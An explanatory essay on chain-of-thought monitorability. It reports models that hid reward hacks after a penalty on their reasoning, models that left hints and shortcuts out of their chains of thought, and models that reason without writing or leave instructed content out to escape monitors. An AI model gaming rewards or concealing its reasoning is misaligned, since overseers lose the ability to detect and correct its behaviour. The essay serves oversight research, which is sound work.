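Google saw this effect in a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became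 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, hacks the model did not mention became about four times as common, while those it openly mentioned fell by only a tenth. Much of the 61% drop in hacking terms would then come from the model writing less about each hack. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, the hacking terms stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

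### Where o1's and R1's training judged the reasoning

OpenAI's statement that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought is hard to square with deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI fine-tuned o1 on chains of thought about policy. DeepSeek put pressure on R1's reasoning at more points:

| Training stage | What judged the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | A check that it was between the right markers |
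| R1, both rounds of reinforcement learning | The language reward |
| R1, second fine-tuning | A filter against mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code |
| R1, helpfulness reward | Nothing: it covered only the final summary |
| R1, safety reward | A reward model that scored the reasoning and the answer together |
| o1, fine-tuning on safety rules | A judge that chose which chains the model would learn from |
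| o1, reinforcement learning on safety rules | Nothing, by Rodriguez's account: OpenAI hid the text from the judge |

Training still changes the reasoning when it is hidden from the judge. GRPO, for example, gives the chain of thought the same advantage as the answer, so reasoning that tends to come before a high-scoring answer becomes more common. But making the reasoning look better than it is does not increase the reward.

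The fine-tuning of o1 is milder pressure than Google's penalty. The model learned to reproduce a fixed set of examples, so it could not search for new wording that would satisfy the judge. But the judge had read the reasoning when it picked those examples, and o1 learned to write chains of thought that apply the rules well. When o1 recites a rule before refusing, it may be doing so out of learned habit, so the text is weaker evidence of why it refused than the same text would be from a model without this training.

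R1's safety reward is closer to Google's penalty. DeepSeek trained the reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". If R1 writes about helping with a dangerous request and then refuses, the reward model could mark the whole response as unsafe because of the reasoning. R1 would earn a higher reward by refusing without writing about helping. The effect was probably small, since DeepSeek included general requests only in the last 400 steps of training. R1's score on HarmBench also fell by 23 points when the judge could see its reasoning, so much objectionable text remained there.

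### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers have no full record of a model's actual reasoning to compare with its chain of thought, but they can add a known influence to a question and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with other people, and another suggested a way to exploit the grader.

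The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs that contained a hint. Young then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash did so in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Training and model family predicted the acknowledgement rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to agreement (53.9%).

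The rates depend partly on how cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart, so small differences between models mean little, but the 50-point range is too wide to explain this way. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who see only the answer miss most of them.

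Young followed the design of a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. When the models in that experiment used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also examined reinforcement learning that made a model exploit hints more often. The model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, so an outcome reward can lead a model to take shortcuts it doesn't mention, even without a penalty on its written reasoning.

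Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. In another experiment that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An overseer cares more about harmful hints, so an average over all hints could make the written reasoning look less useful for monitoring than it is.

Leaving out the hint does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's supposed opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for option C, and those arguments might then decide the answer. The paper's experiments used small chat models with 3 to 8 billion weights, so they are limited evidence about reasoning models. Even if the argument is right,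 the reader does not learn that the professor's opinion played a part.

Monitoring can work even when the written reasoning is only partly faithful. Suppose a model leaves 36.4% of its shortcuts unmentioned, as at the end of Google's run, and each omission is independent. The chance that five shortcuts in a row go unmentioned is 0.6%, so a developer checking whether the model takes shortcuts would soon find out. But a monitor that has to stop every harmful action would miss more than a third of them if it relied on the model to mention them.

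OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that monitoring the reasoning will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other methods. They also warn that this kind of monitoring may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

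### Reasoning that is not written down

Even if training puts no pressure on the written reasoning, a model may get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. If it no longer needs the text to work out a plan, it can carry out the plan without revealing it.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their chain of thought should contain, an ability researchers call controllability. It also reported that controllability fell as post-training and test-time compute increased. These results are somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning text is less likely to be able to hide something from a monitor.

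By November, the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. It also links the ability to reason without writing to better pretraining, measured by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(y_{t+1} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t)\Big)$$

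Perplexity is the pretraining penalty from the start of the report, averaged over *T* tokens and then exponentiated. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity tend to be better at unwritten reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers conclude from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

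The finding creates a problem because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Even developers who choose not to penalise the reasoning text can hardly make their base models worse at predicting text.

Changes to a model's architecture can add to the effect. A looped transformer passes the text through the same layers several times, so it can do more sequential steps than an ordinary transformer before it writes anything. GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), which also gathers evidence for the link with perplexity.

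Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. OpenAI does not believe that training pressure on the text caused the decline. If OpenAI is right, leaving the reasoning alone during training was not enough to keep it useful for monitoring.

Tests outside the company support this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the difference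 is large.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long chains. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being instructed to. AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

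Training might also be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own response. The idea rests on mutual information, which for a question *x*, a chain *c* and a response *y* is the average of

$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

If a response has a probability of 0.25 given the question alone and 1 once the chain of thought is also known, the chain supplies two bits of information about the response. Rewarding the model for this information requires no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The researchers tried this reward on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models that had not been altered this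 way, the extra training also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain of thought. But a chain can supply information about a response by stating it in advance, without giving the real reasons for it.
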